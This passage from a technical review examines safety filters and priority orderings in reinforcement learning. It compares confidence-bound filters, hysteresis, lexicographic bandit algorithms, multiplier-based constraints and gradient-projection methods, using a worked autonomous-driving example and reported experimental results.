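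| Filter compares τ with | Slow merge wrongly excluded | Fast merge wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| the estimate | 16% | 21% |
| the upper bound | 0.2% | 88% |
| the lower bound | 83% | 0.3% |

If σ were the same for every action and never changed, moving the threshold to −0.248 for the upper bound or −0.052 for the lower one would give the same results. Intervals are useful because their width varies with how often the agent has tried an action. The test is nearly exact for frequently tried actions and leaves a wide margin for rarely tried ones.

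The slack filter's cutoff is uncertain too. An action is certainly unacceptable if its upper bound is more than δ below the highest lower bound of any action. It is certainly acceptable if its lower bound is within δ of the highest upper bound among the others. At σ = 0.02, the threshold filter sorts all four actions, but a slack filter with δ = 0.08 sorts only braking and leaves the rest undecided.

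### Why a wrongful exclusion lasts

The agent tends to correct wrongful admissions by trying the admitted actions. The car takes the fast merge, has collisions, and lowers its estimate. But an excluded action produces no new data, so a mistaken estimate persists. This can happen with single estimates too, if the agent explores only actions in the admissible set. Suppose the car averages the results of its first five slow merges. The chance of at least one collision is 41%, and a single collision lowers the average to −0.20. The filter then excludes the slow merge, and the car never tries it often enough to learn that the true risk is 10%.

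An upper-bound filter avoids this trap because, after five tries, the interval is still wide enough to reach above the threshold. A lower-bound filter makes the trap worse because an action the agent has never tried has the widest interval. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the same danger in a method that scores actions partly by their uncertainty, where a large weight on uncertainty discourages exploratory actions and prevents the agent from learning the best policy.

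A designer with a good simulator can use one bound in simulation and the other on the road, so that the car tries undecided actions only where collisions are harmless.

### When no action passes

At σ = 0.05, the lower-bound filter rejects all four actions in about 23% of decisions, although three of them are acceptable. The agent then needs a fallback. The filter in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) applies a threshold to single estimates and replaces a rejected action with the one that has the highest estimated safety value. This fallback is always available, but it relies on the same estimates that may have caused the filter to reject acceptable actions.

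Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent an emergency stop instead. Their method, MASE, predicts the immediate cost of each action and admits only actions whose upper cost bound is within the limit. If no action in a new state passes, the agent stops before acting, the episode restarts, and the step that led there receives a penalty of

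c / (smallest half-width among the actions in the new state)

where c is a constant. Early in training the intervals are wide and the stop may have been unnecessary, so the penalty is small. As the intervals narrow, the penalty grows, and the agent also recalculates the penalties in its stored experience. It gradually learns to stay out of states that have no provably safe action. On grid worlds and the simulated robot tasks of Safety Gym, MASE outperformed earlier methods without breaking a safety constraint, even during training.

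The stop has to be available and safe in every state, which is doubtful for a car halfway across a junction. MASE also bounds the cost of a single step, while a Q-value covers all future steps. Wachi and colleagues handle a limit on total cost by turning it into a running budget. After each step, the agent subtracts that step's cost and divides the remainder by γ. This avoids estimating long-run values, but it applies only to limits that must hold in every episode, so it can't handle a 15% limit on the average risk of collision.

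### Ranked objectives in a bandit problem

The theory is clearest for lexicographic bandits, in which each try of an arm brings a fresh, independent reward for every ranked objective. Even here some arms stay undecided forever. Hüyük and Tekin (2019), in *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit*, point out that if two arms tie on the first objective, no amount of data can prove it, because a tiny difference always remains possible. An algorithm that excluded undecided arms could therefore throw away the best one. Theirs, PF-LEX, keeps them:

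1. It computes an interval for every arm, with a half-width that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often.
2. It finds the arm with the highest upper bound on the first objective. It keeps every arm whose interval overlaps that arm's interval, then every arm whose interval overlaps one of those, and so on along the chain.
3. If any arm in the chain has a half-width above ε/2, where ε is a precision the designer chooses, it tries one of these arms.
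4. Otherwise it filters the remaining arms in the same way on each lower objective except the last, and picks the arm with the highest upper bound on the last one.

If two arms are tied and both intervals contain their true value, the intervals overlap, so the chain keeps the arms together. But a chain can also connect arms whose values are far apart. In the driving example, neighbouring actions differ in safety by 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. At a half-width of 0.045, each interval reaches the next, so the fast merge stays in the set with braking although it is 0.14 less safe.

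The researchers measure regret as a total over T rounds, and they count a loss on a lower objective only in rounds where the chosen arm ties for best on all the higher ones. With ε = T^(−1/3), they prove that this regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with T^(1/2) for good algorithms with one objective.

The PF-LEX experiment used three arms and 100,000 rounds, with results averaged over 100 runs. On the first objective, two arms had a success rate of 0.5 and the third had a rate of 0.4. On the second objective, the best arm's success rate was always 0.5, while the third arm's varied between settings. Dividing the reported regret by the 0.1 gap on the first objective gives the number of rounds in which the agent chose the third arm.

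| Third arm's success rate on the second objective | Rounds with the third arm, ε = 0.1 | Rounds with the third arm, ε = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,640 | 98,200 |
| 0.5 | 8,060 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 6,790 | 528 |

With ε = 0.32, the agent stops narrowing its intervals at a half-width of 0.16, which is too wide to detect a gap of 0.1. The third arm therefore stays in the set, and the second objective determines the choice. When the third arm does well on that objective, the agent takes it 98% of the time, so the priority order has almost no effect. With ε = 0.1, the filter works, but each arm needs about 7,230 tries first. The theoretical recommendation is about 0.02, but the researchers did not use it in this experiment because it would require more than 200,000 tries per arm.

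The problem is easier when the required level on each objective is known. Another of their algorithms, NOM-LEX, admits an arm if its upper bound reaches a given level on every objective, much like a threshold filter that admits undecided actions. If no arm passes, it tries each arm once. Its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, but that limit can be large. With the level at 0.45, an arm worth 0.40 typically passes for about its first 15,000 tries. An arm that clearly fails on one objective drops out early, even if it is close to the level on another. Average regret on the first objective was 285 when the third arm's success rate on the second objective was 0.1, and 4,450 when that rate was 0.5.

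### Precision for the lower objectives

If the filter keeps actions it cannot yet rule out on the first objective, it can remove the best action on the second. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, give an example with three actions, worth (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1). The first action is best. On the first objective, the filter removes the second action but keeps the third, because 4 is too close to 5 to rule it out. On the second objective, the third action's 10 beats the first action's 5, so the filter removes the best action and leaves one worth only 1 on the third objective.

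This difficulty prevented the tolerance rule δ + 2ε from carrying over to the speed objective. The extra slack it needs has no limit unless the trade-off between objectives is limited. *Multiple Trade-offs* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes such a limit, λ, so that an arm can beat the best arm on one objective by at most λ times its largest shortfall on a more important objective.

The required tolerance follows in a few steps. Suppose every estimate is within c of its true value:

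1. On the first objective, the δ + 2ε rule with δ = 0 and ε = c keeps every arm within 2c of the highest estimate, so an arm that passes can be worse than the best arm by up to 4c.
2. It can therefore be better on the second objective by up to 4λc, and errors in the estimates can add another 2c.
3. The filter on the second objective must therefore keep every arm within (2 + 4λ)c.

Repeating the argument gives a tolerance of (2 + 4λ + … + 4λ^(i−1))c on objective i. To remove an arm with a given gap, the agent needs a half-width 1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1) times smaller than on the first objective, so the number of samples grows with the square of this factor.

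| λ | Tolerance on objectives 1, 2 and 3 | Samples for the same gap, relative to objective 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2c, 2c, 2c | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2c, 6c, 10c | 1, 4, 9 |
| 2 | 2c, 10c, 26c | 1, 9, 49 |

In the driving example, λ is much larger. We divide the speed values by 4 so that the highest is 1. Holding speed then gains 0.25 in speed over braking and loses 0.01 in safety, so λ is at least 25. At λ = 25, the tolerance on speed is 102c, and separating two speed values takes 676 times as many samples as separating two safety values the same distance apart.

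*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, November 2025) uses these tolerances to keep regret low while also identifying the best arm. Both of its algorithms always try the remaining arm with the widest interval. The first, LexElim-Out, finishes with one objective before starting on the next. It keeps the arms within 2c of the highest estimate, and the agent computes c from its own data. LexElim-Out doesn't need λ, but the designer must specify how many arms tie for best at each level, because the algorithm uses that number to decide when to move on. On the top objective, it matches the best known guarantees for a single objective.

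LexElim-In needs λ instead, and filters on all the objectives in every round, with wider tolerances for the lower-priority ones. It can then drop an arm early if the arm is nearly as good as the best on the first objective but far behind on the third. LexElim-In can therefore need fewer samples than the proven minimum for an agent that sees only one objective.

Both algorithms ran on a problem with three objectives and ten arms, over 10,000 rounds and ten trials. Regret levelled off on every objective for both algorithms, and more slowly for PF-LEX. A single-objective method did well on the first objective but kept accumulating regret on the others. In tests with 10, 20 and 30 arms, LexElim-In identified the best arm with the fewest samples, and its lead grew with the number of arms. The test favored LexElim-In because the gaps on the lower objectives were twice as large as on the first.

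*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) presents a version for arms that describe pairs, such as a user and a product. It represents each arm as a matrix and assumes that a few hidden factors determine the arm's rewards. Trying one arm then also provides information about similar ones, and the interval is widest for arms unlike any the agent has tried. The algorithm, Lexi-LowGLM, first explores at random to find the hidden factors, then filters with the same tolerances as LexElim-In. The proof that regret grows roughly as √T on every objective also assumes bounded rewards and noise, a known and well-behaved form for the reward function, a suitable distribution for the random exploration, and a known λ.

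In experiments with ten arms, three objectives and 10,000 rounds, Lexi-LowGLM did much better on the lower objectives than a method that ignored those objectives and another that ignored the hidden factors. But a version that added up the upper bounds with fixed weights had the lowest regret on both lower objectives. This comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the weighted version also refitted its estimates to the full history in every round. It took 228 seconds per trial, compared with 4 for Lexi-LowGLM. With two hidden factors, the filter kept several arms, and regret on the third objective was still rising at the end.

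The researchers multiplied the half-widths from the theory by 0.004 in these experiments, and the *Multiple Trade-offs* experiments used a factor of 0.1. The proven guarantee does not cover intervals narrowed this much, so the good results do not show that a filter with guaranteed intervals would be practical.

### How many trials a decision takes

For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows how many trials a guaranteed interval needs. The average of n independent trials differs from the true mean by w or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nw²). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

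n = ln(40) / (2w²) ≈ 1.84 / w²

In the Space Traders task, a policy had to succeed with probability 0.88. If the agent observes a success rate of 0.90, it needs about 4,600 trials to narrow the confidence interval's half-width to 0.02, which puts the lower bound at 0.88. If it observes 0.85, it needs about 2,050 trials to narrow the half-width to 0.03, which puts the upper bound at 0.88. But the observed rate can be lower than the true rate. If the true rate is 0.90, the agent needs a half-width of 0.01, and therefore about 18,400 trials, to reach the right decision with 95% probability.

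The agents in that task had only about 2,200 episodes per policy, yet those that chose whole policies and used a falling learning rate were almost always right. They did not have to prove that their choice was right. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes the largest possible variance, 0.25, while a success rate of 0.90 has a variance of 0.09. Using the true variance and a Gaussian approximation reduces the required number of trials from 4,600 to about 860.

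An algorithm that checks its confidence intervals after every trial needs wider intervals, because each check is another chance of error. The formula in *Beyond the Lower Bound* covers all arms, objectives and rounds at once and allows for noisier rewards. With four arms and two objectives, an arm must be tried about 190,000 times before its interval has a half-width of 0.02.

Some of these trials are dangerous. The fast merge lies 0.04 below the safety threshold, so showing that it is unacceptable takes about 1,150 tries by Hoeffding's inequality. At a 19% risk of collision, the car would crash about 220 times during those tries.

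### What is lost over several steps

In Q-learning, the samples are learning targets, which are not independent and whose average shifts as the agent's other estimates change. An interval based on the number of updates can therefore narrow around a wrong value. In the earlier example, the maximum in the target raised the average estimate for the fast merge from −0.19 to −0.136. After 20,000 updates, Hoeffding's formula would give an interval from about −0.146 to −0.126. This whole interval lies above the threshold, so the agent would classify the fast merge as acceptable with an apparent confidence of 95%.

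The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes a method for small, tabular problems that puts confidence bounds on rewards, costs and transition probabilities instead of on Q-values. The method limits both the reward lost and how much the agent violates its constraints.

*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* filters Q-values with the tolerances derived above. Its algorithm, LLRL, works backwards from the last step of an episode. Each interval covers the error added at one step, and the proof sums these errors over the episode. The proof requires rewards and transitions to be linear in known features. Any finite table meets this condition if each state-action pair has its own feature, but the intervals are then very wide. With ten states, four actions, two objectives and ten-step episodes, the half-width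 after n visits in 10,000 episodes is at least 750/√n. Even for an action taken in every episode, that is at least 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The main text reports no experiments.

Practical systems use rougher measures of uncertainty, such as the spread of estimates within an ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) trained ten Q-networks to drive through simulated junctions. Each network stored a random half of the experience and added the output of a separate fixed, random network to its own, which makes the ten estimates differ more in unfamiliar situations. After training, the agent rejected any action for which the standard deviation of the ten values exceeded 20% of their mean. It then took the remaining action with the highest average value. If none remained, it gave way and could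 brake harder than usual.

This filter removed all collisions in traffic like that seen in training, and most collisions in unfamiliar traffic. Because it operated only after training, it could not stop the agent from learning about the actions the filter rejected. The 20% cutoff was based on the observation that, in familiar traffic, the ratio for the chosen action averaged about 4% and was below 15% in 99% of cases. The cutoff does not correspond to any probability that the true value lies within a given range. If all ten networks share an error, their estimates agree and the action passes the filter.

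The ratio would also work poorly for the safety values in the driving example because they are close to zero. If every action has a standard deviation of 0.02, the ratio is 40% for braking and 11% for a fast merge, so a 20% cutoff would reject braking and keep the fast merge. Using the standard deviation itself, or a lower bound such as the mean minus two standard deviations, would avoid this.

Other methods build the caution into the estimate or into a model of the environment. *Conservative Safety Critic*, described in the survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), trains its network to overestimate the probability of failure, so applying a plain threshold to its estimate works like testing the cautious bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) learns a set of possible models of the environment and looks several steps ahead to correct unsafe actions. Its guarantee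 assumes that the set contains the true environment with high probability.

*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) scores both the learned action and one from a separate safety controller, using an ensemble that predicts the distribution of returns. The car follows the learned policy when uncertainty is low and favors the safer option when it is high, with no fixed cutoff. In simulated left turns, right turns and straight crossings, the method was safer than the baselines without slowing traffic. However, the controller guarantees safety for only one step, and limits on steering and braking can break even that guarantee. It also doesn't account for changes in the movement of obstacles.

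None of these driving and robotics methods passes the actions left after filtering to a ranked series of learned objectives. Their results support using uncertainty to screen out unsafe actions, but do not show whether a prioritized agent would choose better among the actions that remain.

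## Can the hard filter be softened or replaced?

Confidence bounds show how far an agent can trust an estimate, but they leave the filter with a sharp cutoff. A designer can also change the rule that selects actions by giving the filter a memory or, more drastically, by replacing it with a constraint on the average performance of the whole policy.

### A filter with memory

A filter can use hysteresis, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it does not switch constantly near 20. An action enters the admissible set when its estimate reaches an upper level and leaves only when the estimate falls below a lower one. Between the two levels, the action keeps its current status.

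In the driving example, the designer could replace the threshold of −0.15 with an entry level of −0.12 and an exit level of −0.18. The table lists eight successive noisy estimates for the slow merge (true value −0.10) and the fast merge (true value −0.19).

| Check | Slow merge estimate | Single cutoff | With memory | Fast merge estimate | Single cutoff | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
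| 1 | −0.10 | in | in | −0.19 | out | out |
| 2 | −0.16 | out | in | −0.11 | in | in |
| 3 | −0.13 | in | in | −0.16 | out | in |
| 4 | −0.17 | out | in | −0.17 | out | in |
| 5 | −0.12 | in | in | −0.14 | in | in |
| 6 | −0.16 | out | in | −0.17 | out | in |
| 7 | −0.09 | in | in | −0.16 | out | in |
| 8 | −0.14 | in | in | −0.20 | out | out |

The slow merge changes status six times with the single cutoff but stays in the set throughout with memory. However, one estimate that is high by chance also causes the filter with memory to admit the fast merge for six checks in a row, while the single cutoff admits it only twice.

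Over a long run, this rule still makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, because an action needs stronger evidence to change its status. The next table assumes that errors are Gaussian with σ = 0.05 and that checks are far enough apart to be independent.

| | Single cutoff | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Slow merge changes status between checks | 27% | 10% |
| Slow merge wrongly excluded | 16% | 8% |
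| Fast merge wrongly admitted | 21% | 12% |
| Average length of a wrongful admission | 1.3 checks | 1.7 checks |

Memory becomes a problem when the noise dies down. Suppose an unacceptable action with a true value of −0.17 enters the set early in training, and a falling learning rate then makes its estimate exact. The estimate settles above the exit level, so the action stays in the set forever, whereas a single cutoff would have removed it. The designer can prevent this by setting the exit level at the threshold, −0.15, and the entry level at −0.11. The slow merge can still enter, but an acceptable action with a true value of −0.13 may now stay out forever.

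The agent also has to remember each action's status. A table can store it for every state, but an agent that uses a deep network rarely encounters exactly the same state twice. Such an agent could instead carry the status over from the previous step of the episode. The status would then have to be part of the state, because it affects which actions the agent can take next.

*Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) applied hysteresis to learned control policies, using PPO in a problem with continuous actions and a deep Q-network in one with discrete actions. No study appears to have tested hysteresis on the admissible sets of a prioritized Q-learning agent.

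Hysteretic Q-learning is a different method with a similar name. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) explains that it helps several agents learn together by using a smaller learning rate to lower estimates than to raise them. This makes estimates optimistic, which is dangerous in a safety filter. If downward corrections were half as large, the fast merge's estimate would settle around −0.105 and pass the threshold.

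### A fixed rule at the top

Some restrictions don't use value estimates, so noise in the estimates can't affect them. For example, the top objective in Li and Czarnecki's driving agent is a hand-written rule against invalid lane changes. The car has nine actions, seven for its speed and two for changing lanes. The rule uses only three facts about the car's position. It removes a change to the left or right if there is no lane on that side, and removes both changes inside an intersection.

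The rule also protects the filters below it. Without it, an invalid lane change with a greatly overestimated safety value could raise the slack cutoff for every other action. But the rule does little to reduce the upward bias in the learning target. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, going from nine equally good actions to seven reduces the bias before discounting only from 0.8ε to 0.75ε.

Few safety requirements are this simple. Li and Czarnecki's learned safety objective penalizes the car when the time to a collision is under three seconds and still falling. Their calculation of that time was too crude for some situations, so they turned the penalty off in those situations. A fixed rule using the same calculation would have the same errors. They did not train an agent without the lane-change rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown. They expected a learning agent would have found this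 objective trivial to learn.

### Filtering continuous actions

A robot arm can move its joints in infinitely many ways, so it can't check every action against a cutoff. Prioritized soft Q-decomposition, the method by Rietz and colleagues, filters a sample of actions instead. For each more important objective i, it defines an indicator cᵢ(s, a), which is 1 if the action passes that objective's slack filter and 0 otherwise. The combined value for n objectives is

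Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a)

Since ln 1 = 0, a permitted action keeps its value for the last objective. A forbidden action gets a value of −∞. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), so forbidden actions have a probability of zero.

To find permitted actions, the agent draws candidates from the policies it has learned for the more important objectives, since these mostly propose actions that are good enough. It rejects candidates that fail any indicator and chooses among the rest by their value for the last objective. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that the method relies on a computationally heavy grid search to estimate values over continuous actions, and that it can fail when the objectives' Q-values differ in scale.

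Only the choice among permitted actions is soft, and the boundary that determines which actions are permitted is still hard. With the driving example's speed values, the car would merge slowly 67% of the time, hold its speed 24% of the time and brake 9% of the time. If a small error led the filter to permit the fast merge, the probability of that action would jump from zero to 64%. With an ordinary filter it would jump to 100%, so the soft choice makes the jump smaller but does not remove it.

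Chatter is less of a problem because the safety values, and therefore the boundary, stay fixed while the agent learns the next objective. However, any errors in the safety values also go uncorrected during that time.

Rietz and colleagues varied the tolerance in their navigation task, with five training runs per value. At 0.25 or less, the agent avoided the obstacle but could not get better at reaching the goal. At 3.98 or more, it reached the goal by driving through the obstacle. At 0.63 and 1.58, it did well on both objectives.

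One of the comparison methods softened the boundary by allowing forbidden actions but subtracting 100 from the lower-priority reward each time the agent took one. Like the other comparison methods, it got worse at avoiding the obstacle. A different penalty might have worked better, but the designer would then have to choose weights again.

### Constraining the average with a multiplier

Policy-gradient methods train a network that outputs the probability of each action, so they do not need to derive actions from Q-values. They adjust the network's parameters θ in the direction that most increases the expected return J(θ). A priority order then constrains the return of the whole policy instead of filtering actions in every state.

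In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent first finds the best return it can achieve on the top objective, k₁. It then solves

maximize J₂(θ) subject to J₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − δ

by adding the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, much like the weight on cost in constrained reinforcement learning:

J₂(θ) + λ · [ J₁(θ) − k₁ + δ ]

After each update, the multiplier changes in proportion to the shortfall, with a step size η, and never falls below zero:

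λ ← max( 0, λ + η · [ k̂₁ − δ − Ĵ₁(θ) ] )

The method is therefore a weighted sum whose weights are adjusted automatically. The agent learns the top objective fastest, the multiplier more slowly and the second objective more slowly still, so the faster processes have nearly settled whenever a slower one updates.

A constraint on the average permits things that a filter forbids. Suppose every junction is like the one in the driving example, each decision ends the episode, and the designer keeps δ at 0.08. Always braking gives a safety of −0.05, so the average must be at least −0.13. The fastest policy that meets this requirement merges slowly two thirds of the time and fast one third of the time. The slack filter with exact values would never merge fast. (In practice, Skalse and colleagues let δ shrink towards zero, and the car would end up always braking.)

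The estimates of J₁ and k₁ are noisy because they come from sampled episodes or from a value network called a critic. An error that raises both equally cancels out, as it does in a slack filter. But if the agent measures k₁ over 100 episodes of braking, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.022, so it could easily be −0.03 instead of −0.05. The requirement then rises to −0.11, and the share of fast merges falls from 33% to 11%. This change is gradual, whereas the same error in a filter could remove an action completely. With a δ of 0.01, however, the requirement would be −0.04, which no policy can meet, so the multiplier would keep growing and the car would eventually ignore speed.

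Skalse and colleagues prove that if the underlying method reaches an optimum for a single objective, their version reaches an optimum that respects the priority order for several objectives. The guarantee is approximate, with an error that depends on how well the networks can represent the policy and its values.

### The filter and the multiplier in three tasks

Skalse and colleagues compared a deep Q-network that used a slack filter, two multiplier agents based on the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO, and three earlier methods for constrained reinforcement learning. In all three tasks, the prioritized agents had to minimize a safety cost first and maximize reward second. They trained each method ten times on each task.

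In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and is penalized for leaving a safe region. The filtering agent earned more reward than the multiplier agents, and about as much as ordinary agents trained without the safety objective. Plots of its policies show that it sometimes left the safe region, while the multiplier agents were good at staying inside. An agent can earn high rewards without ever leaving the region, so none of the three agents found the ideal policy. Performance changed fairly gradually when the researchers varied the filter's slack from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

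In the grid task GridNav, one move in ten goes in a random direction. The filtering agent was the safest but mostly stayed near its starting square and earned no reward. The two multiplier agents were less safe, but they usually reached the goal and earned the most reward.

Overcautious filtering could have caused this. The slack was only 5% of the best estimated value, so it was very small wherever the best action was nearly safe. If that action had a value of −0.1, the slack would be 0.005. Suppose random moves are equally likely in four directions and an unsafe square carries a penalty of 1. Standing next to one then adds an expected penalty of 0.025 per step, five times the slack. The filter could therefore reject every route that passes an unsafe square, even with accurate estimates. Alternatively, if all routes to the goal carry some extra risk, staying near the start is the correct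 behavior under a strict priority order. The study tested neither explanation.

In the third task, a car had to cross an intersection in dense traffic. Agents trained with each of the methods collided about as often as one that acted at random, but they still learned to earn more reward. The A2C version of the multiplier method was one of the two constrained methods that earned the most. Skalse and colleagues say the agents failed gracefully, since they improved on the second objective when the first was too hard. But a designer who put safety first could see rewards rise and miss that the agent had failed to learn its top priority.

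These comparisons do not isolate the selection rule, because the filtering agent and the multiplier agents also learned in different ways.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

Qiu and colleagues avoid the multiplier. Their method, LPPG-RL, calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each objective, the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that objective most. It then looks for the direction d closest to the least important objective's gradient that satisfies

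gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every more important objective i

The method removes the part of a gradient that conflicts with more important objectives, so a small step in the corrected direction makes none of them worse, to a first approximation. For example, if a network has two parameters, a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a speed gradient of (−1, 1), the dot product of the gradients is −1, so following the speed gradient would reduce safety. The method instead moves in the direction (0, 1), which improves speed and leaves safety unchanged. With several important objectives, fixing one conflict can create another, so the method repeats the correction until the direction conflicts with none of them.

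The condition is itself a sharp boundary, and noise can push a gradient across it. If the true safety gradient is (1, 0) and the speed gradient is (−0.2, 1), their dot product is −0.2, so following the speed gradient reduces safety. But if the agent estimates the safety gradient as (1, 0.3), the dot product becomes −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the speed gradient looks harmless. Each mistake changes the policy only slightly, so random errors may average out over many updates, but errors that keep pointing the same way accumulate.

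According to Qiu and colleagues, this can happen early in training, when the agent has seen few states and its biased estimates make harmful directions look acceptable. The agent then collects most of its experience where the least important objective does well, which reinforces the bias. Their remedy, subproblem exploration, picks one objective at random for each update and ignores all the less important ones. If no useful direction exists, the method moves up to the next more important objective.

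They tested the method in a navigation task where the agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle, reach a green goal and then reach a red one, in that order of importance. The table gives average returns over ten runs. An obstacle score of 0 means no collisions, and an asterisk marks an objective they counted as not completed.

| Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Green goal | Red goal |
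|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection method | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246* |
| Skalse and colleagues' multiplier method with PPO | 100 | −10* | 753 | 382* |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 98 | 0 | 199* | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full method completed all four objectives, and this held when the researchers reversed the order of the goals. Without subproblem exploration, the agent did better on the red goal than on the more important green one. Tercan and Prabhu's method scored higher than LPPG-RL on the green goal in this task, so it would rank higher under a strict priority order, regardless of the red-goal scores. But the gap of 44 is small compared with the variation between runs.

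In a simpler version with a single goal, only LPPG-RL reliably avoided the obstacle. It scored 427 on reaching the goal, while the other methods scored more than 700.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority, with five runs per method. LPPG-RL achieved a higher average forward reward than PPO trained on a weighted sum with default weights (108 compared with 62) and a lower energy cost (16 compared with 27). Its score for staying upright was slightly lower (543 compared with 571). They attribute this to subproblem exploration, which devotes only part of the training to that objective.
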